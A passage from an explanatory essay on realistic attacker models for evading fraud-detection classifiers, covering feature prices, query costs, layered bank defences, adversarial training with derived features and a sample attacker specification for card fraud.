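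Uncertainty about the attacker's strength causes a similar problem. According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), most defences target one predefined threat and perform much worse against others. Training a separate model for each threat level works, but every added level requires training another model.

### What a defender can do

A bank can start by replacing each price with a range, then train its fraud classifier using the low-end prices and compare that classifier with the masked baseline. A lender whose good borrowers also respond to the rule should check its errors at both ends of each range.

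Testing only at average prices makes a classifier look safer than it is. Suppose a thief can get past it with either a new card or a trusted email address, and each costs $10 or $30 with equal probability, independently of the other. At average prices, evasion costs $20. But the thief will choose whichever is cheaper, so he pays $10 three times out of four and $30 otherwise, an average of $15. Testing at average prices never underestimates the attacker's average cost, because he can always choose the cheaper option.

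The bank should also report how far each price could move before the result changes. For the IEEE-CIS payments and a thief with $10, this takes only simple arithmetic:

| Feature | Assumed price | When the thief's options change |
|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | above $9.80 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | above $9.90 |
| Card | $20.00 | at $10 or below |

The bank could underestimate the device price by a factor of 90 without affecting the result, but the result would change if the card price halved. The bank should therefore focus on improving its estimate of the card price. If the thief seeks profit, the bank can count the payments that become worth attacking when the card price falls. For a fall from $20 to $5, these are the payments between $5 and $20 that he can get through only with a new card.

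For numeric features, the defender can tell from the cheapest attack how much an error in each price matters. If that attack adds 30 likes to a Twitter account, an error of one cent in the price of a like changes the estimated cost of evasion by 30 cents, unless another attack is cheaper at the correct price.

Finally, the bank should reserve at least one kind of attack for testing only. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) does something similar for images, training classifiers against L-infinity attacks and testing them on L1 and L2 attacks and on ordinary image corruption. For tables, Silva and colleagues' AURORA runs five attacks and reports both an overall score and a worst-case score based on the most effective attack for each goal. The worst-case score is safer to rely on, provided the attacks produce valid records.

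The bank can also test its picture of the attacker against its own fraud cases, which show changes that real thieves were able and willing to make. These cases won't include thieves the bank never caught, or attacks that become worthwhile only after the bank changes its classifier.

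## What else a realistic attacker model should state

Feasibility rules, prices and gains show which attacks would be profitable for a thief who already knows how to carry them out. In most experiments so far, the thief learns how at no charge, by reading the classifier's gradients or querying it without limit. He also faces a single classifier that never changes, and each edit affects only the edited column. Real thieves have to guess more and pay for their mistakes, but they can also change many features with one action, and they adapt when a bank blocks them.

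### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of optimised attacks in the records of a working phishing detector. The detector compares images of web pages with the brands phishers imitate. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that looked like deliberate evasions.

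The tricks were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 restyled the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped part of the image, and some combined several tricks. Phishers have used such methods for decades, and none requires a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the phishers arrived at these tricks, because the finished pages don't show it.

The study's sample could also have missed the most successful attacks. The detector would have given a confident score to any page that fooled it completely, so no analyst would have seen that page. A phisher who used gradients well would probably have produced pages like that. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

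Attackers who don't compute gradients still adapt. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes phishers who make their sites differ from the brand they imitate, because a detector that compares images easily catches an exact copy. Gilmer and colleagues give the older example of spammers who misspell the words that filters look for.

Outsiders usually know little about the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. People could usually either query a model and see its outputs or do neither. Research on black-box evasion assumed more queries than most of the respondents' systems would allow. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online AI groups, so the sample isn't random, and it covers AI in general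 rather than fraud detection.

Limited knowledge makes attacks less reliable. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. It also describes an exception, in which the antivirus company Cylance sold its detector to home users, so outsiders could take it apart and work out how to make malware look harmless. A fraud classifier that runs only on a bank's servers is much harder to study.

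There is little newer evidence of what attackers do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for that claim. The University of Cambridge's 2025 price data show that manipulators buy account verifications in bulk, but not how they then get past a classifier.

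The 2022 findings may also be out of date. At the time, the head of AI at the security company Sophos argued that criminals needed few resources to optimise an attack compared with building a tool that could produce many different attacks. AI agents can now write much of the code for such a tool.

How much this matters depends on the classifier. A thief who can change only a device, an email domain and a card may guess a combination that works. With 28 changeable features, as in the Home Credit data, an attacker is much less likely to guess the cheapest combination.

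### Failed attempts cost money

Kireev and colleagues charge the attacker nothing for the thousands of scores that their greedy attack needs. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a price for these queries. They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in the class the attacker is trying to avoid. The total cost is

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

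where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries, $c_0$ is the basic cost of each one, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of being flagged, such as a suspended account.

They tested existing attacks on image classifiers and found that at least half of the queries were flagged. They then redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries and more harmless-looking ones. The table compares two versions of the same attack on a commercial detector of sexual images.

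| Version | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The original attack looks cheaper if a tester counts only total queries, but the redesigned version costs less once a flag adds about as much as the query itself. Debenedetti and colleagues base the last column's assumption, that an account can be flagged seven times, on Meta's published rules. From such rules they estimate that a flagged query costs a social media user 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. They call this an educated guess and recommend reporting both total and flagged queries so that others can apply their own prices.

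Being flagged could cost a card thief far more than losing an account costs a social media attacker. If the bank blocks a card after one declined payment and a replacement costs $20, 79 flagged attempts would cost $1,580. A thief who has only three features to change should need far fewer attempts than someone altering an image. He can also spread the cost of his failures over later payments if he reuses a method that works.

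Queries that aren't flagged also add to an attacker's costs. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that attacks designed to avoid flags can send millions of harmless-looking queries for every hundred flagged ones. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks worked less well against commercial cloud services than in laboratory tests, where researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

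Query counts also leave out the attacker's labour. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winning team of two used 320 queries and submitted its last attempt on day 42. The third-placed competitor worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners used about half as many queries but up to 84 person-days, compared with 12. That figure overstates their effort because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did, but they may well have still put in more labour than the third-placed competitor.

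Researchers rarely measure such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 27% didn't mention economics. In their 2023 conference slides, they add that only three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted labour.

### The system around the classifier

A disguised payment has to get past more than the classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers of spam protection at Facebook:

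1. **Automation.** Is a script or bot performing the action?
2. **Access.** Is the account fake or stolen?
3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like an ordinary user's?
4. **Application.** Does the content itself break the rules?

Most research on evasion concerns only the last layer. An attack that sends thousands of automated queries within a short time should fail at the first layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him. Facebook may respond by removing the post, showing a puzzle that is hard for bots, or waiting. The same post can get different responses at different times, which makes it harder for the spammer to learn from each attempt.

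A bank has similar layers, such as fixed rules, limits on repeated attempts and manual review. Suppose a disguised payment has a 50% chance of passing the classifier and an 80% chance of passing all the other layers. If these chances are independent, the payment gets through 40% of the time. They may not be independent, since a stolen card with a clean history helps the thief pass both the classifier and the other layers. The bank should therefore test the layers together where it can.

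Ignoring the surrounding system can make an implausible attack look realistic. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that detects hospital staff who look at patients' records without a good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker also knows 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests. Anyone with much wider access probably works in IT and could bypass the detector.

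Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers have been too generous to attackers and too strict with defences, which researchers require to work inside the model. All 31 evasion defences in a widely available IBM toolbox either filter the model's inputs or improve the model itself. A bank can also make attacks harder by monitoring for the abnormal queries that usually precede them.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* recommends adding rules, retraining regularly so that known evasions stop working, and auditing at random. Random audits also let a defender estimate how often attacks occur instead of guessing. Suppose a bank investigates 1,000 randomly chosen payments and finds five disguised frauds. It would estimate that 0.5% of payments are attacks, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. Under the paper's break-even rule, a bank whose classifier is 90% accurate should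 give up at most 0.45 percentage points of accuracy for complete protection. The bank could give up more accuracy if a missed fraud costs more than a false alarm.

### One change can alter many features

Fraud classifiers rely heavily on derived features, which combine information from several records, such as the average amount spent on a card in a week. Changing one payment also changes the features calculated from it. If $1,200 has been spent on a card in the past hour, including a $100 payment, halving that payment lowers the hourly total to $1,150. Switching to a new card resets the payment count to 1.

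Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, include these effects in training. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Select some of the fraudulent payments in the training data.
2. Search for changes to the amount, time, location, network details or card that make each payment look more honest.
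3. Update the derived features to match each change.
4. Continue training the classifier, here LightGBM, with the altered payments included.

The third step can be slow, because changing the time of a payment alters which other payments fall in the same hour or day. For features computed from many payments, such as a large shop's monthly total, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value at the new time. For features computed from few payments, such as a single card's recent history, they trained separate models to estimate the new value. They dropped the features that these models estimated badly, which hardly affected the classifier's performance.

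They also put a price on each action instead of each column, after interviewing fraud experts. On a scale where all the largest changes together cost 100, the prices are:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change network details | 3 |
| Change location | 4 |
| Change the time | up to 18 |
| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Use a new card with otherwise identical details | 33 |
| Use a completely different card | 49 |

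Melo and colleagues call the values illustrative, and because the scale has no currency, it can't be used to work out whether an attack would make a profit. The price of changing the amount also includes the profit a thief gives up by stealing less, which should be counted in the gain instead.

They tested the method on about 34 million real online card payments, each with about 250 derived features; 1.2% of the payments were fraudulent. They measured how much fraud each classifier caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest payments. The ordinary classifier lost about 30% of its performance under moderate attacks and did no better than guessing under the strongest. Adversarial training prevented these large losses but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

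This measure is an average over fraudulent payments, so we can estimate when the training is worthwhile. If moderate attacks caused a trained classifier no further loss, it would do better overall once thieves disguised about 13% of frauds (4 / 30), or 23% for the larger loss (7 / 30). Any further loss under attack would raise these thresholds.

The "unaltered" test payments include actual frauds from the six weeks after the training and validation periods, along with any disguises the thieves were already using. The ordinary classifier did better on these payments, so thieves probably weren't making the simulated changes often enough to justify training against them. Thieves might start making these changes once a stronger classifier blocked their current methods.

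Melo and colleagues didn't compare their method with training that leaves the derived features unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how much the third step contributed. It also uses one private dataset and an attacker who can see the classifier's scores. A valid test still has to update derived features, because otherwise the attacked record could show a new card that has already made twelve payments that day.

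### Attackers who respond to enforcement

Thieves and money launderers can learn from what a bank blocks. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, model this as a repeated game between banks, launderers and a regulator. In each period, the banks report what their detection models have learned, and the regulator decides which suspicious transfers to freeze. The launderers see which ones it froze and rearrange their transfers for the next period. They choose a new network of transfers, G, to solve

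$$\max_{G^{t+1}} \ \mathbb{E}[\text{laundered value}] - P(\text{detected} \mid \text{policy history})\cdot C,$$

where C is what they lose when the regulator catches them, including seized assets. The chance of detection depends on past enforcement, so every freeze also gives launderers information.

Freezing also removes accounts and transfers from the data that banks use to detect later crimes. Suppose freezing an account today saves $10,000, while watching it for a month loses that money but might expose accounts from which the bank could recover $50,000. Watching is better on average if the chance of exposing them is above 20%. A test that scores each decision separately would always favour freezing.

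The true labels also arrive late, because investigators typically take weeks or months to establish whether a transfer was illegal. If a bank waits eight weeks for its labels and thieves change their methods every six weeks, the bank always trains on methods they have already abandoned. Retraining more often can't solve this on its own.

The launderers' formula has no separate term for the cost of rearranging their transfers, so taken literally, it implies that they would rebuild an entire network of accounts to reduce their risk very slightly. Subtracting a cost for each change, as Kireev and colleagues do for a single payment, would make the model more realistic. Ni and colleagues illustrate their theory with 1.4 million synthetic transactions, so their work provides a way to describe adaptation but doesn't measure how quickly real launderers adapt.

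### Do more details make results easier to manipulate?

Each addition to the attacker model gives researchers another choice. With nine items and three plausible settings for each, there are 19,683 possible attackers, and anyone promoting a defence could pick one that the defence happens to stop. Even one choice can change which model ranks as most robust. When Zeng and colleagues changed only how they treated invalid records, the top model on Lending Club changed from XGBoost to an ensemble.

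Assumptions that weaken the attacker are especially tempting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports successful attacks on seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Those defences had appeared robust because standard attacks struggled to find a useful gradient. A researcher who simply declares that attackers don't use gradients, or can't make many queries, might make the same mistake.

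This is a serious objection, but simple norm limits don't prevent the problem. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers tested new gradient attacks with different settings and numbers of queries, which could unfairly favour some attacks. It introduced a common test procedure, and cost-based tests could have one too. Researchers could agree on a few standard attackers, fix the settings before testing a defence, and publish the raw counts of changes and queries so that others can apply different prices.

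An attacker model should also separate assumptions that weaken the attacker from those that can strengthen him. Leaving out limited knowledge, query costs and the risk of detection only makes a test stricter, but leaving out derived features or adaptation can make it too easy, because the real attacker may have options that the simulated one lacks. A bank should therefore add derived features and adaptation first. It can then run the test once with a fully informed attacker who has no query costs, and again with realistic limits. The difference between the results shows how much of the apparent security depends on those limits.

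Results would still be harder to compare than scores measured at a single standard distance. A bank that wants to know its likely losses can reasonably accept this difficulty, but researchers comparing training algorithms may prefer the simpler test.

### A specification for a card-fraud detector

The form below describes an attacker targeting a hypothetical bank with data like the IEEE-CIS payments. The ranges are illustrative, and a real bank would replace them with its own figures.

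| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a fraudulent payment approved and make a profit | Guessed; past fraud cases can confirm it |
| Changeable features | Device, email domain, card, amount and time of payment | Guessed from what a customer controls |
| Constraints | One valid value per category, a positive amount, and derived features updated after every change | Known from the bank's database |
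| Prices | Device $0.05–$0.50; email domain $0.10–$50, depending on the domain; card $5–$40 | Card range guessed around a market estimate of $20; other ranges guessed |
| Gain | 50–100% of the payment | Amount measured; resale value guessed |
| Knowledge | Sees approvals and declines, but no scores; second test with full knowledge | Guessed |
| Query cost | One card for each declined payment; up to $1 for each approved test payment | Guessed; the bank's logs can show how often thieves retry a declined card |
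| Detection | 10–30% chance that someone stops the money after approval | Guessed; the bank can estimate it from past cases |
| Adaptation | Thieves change methods one to three months after a new block; labels arrive after one to two months | Guessed; the bank can measure the label delay |

Filling in the form shows which guesses matter. Suppose a thief buys cards at $20 each to make a single $70 payment, and there is a 20% chance that someone stops the money after approval. If he would otherwise keep the full amount, he can expect to receive $56 from an approved payment. He spends $20 if the first card works, and another $20 for each card the bank declines before he succeeds.

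| Declined cards | Total spent on cards | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $36 |
| 1 | $40 | $16 |
| 2 | $60 | −$4 |

The attack stops being worthwhile at the second declined card, unless the attacker can apply what he learns to later payments. The bank can look for repeated attempts in its payment logs by linking declined payments that share a device or delivery address, and for reuse by checking whether similar payments followed the first success.
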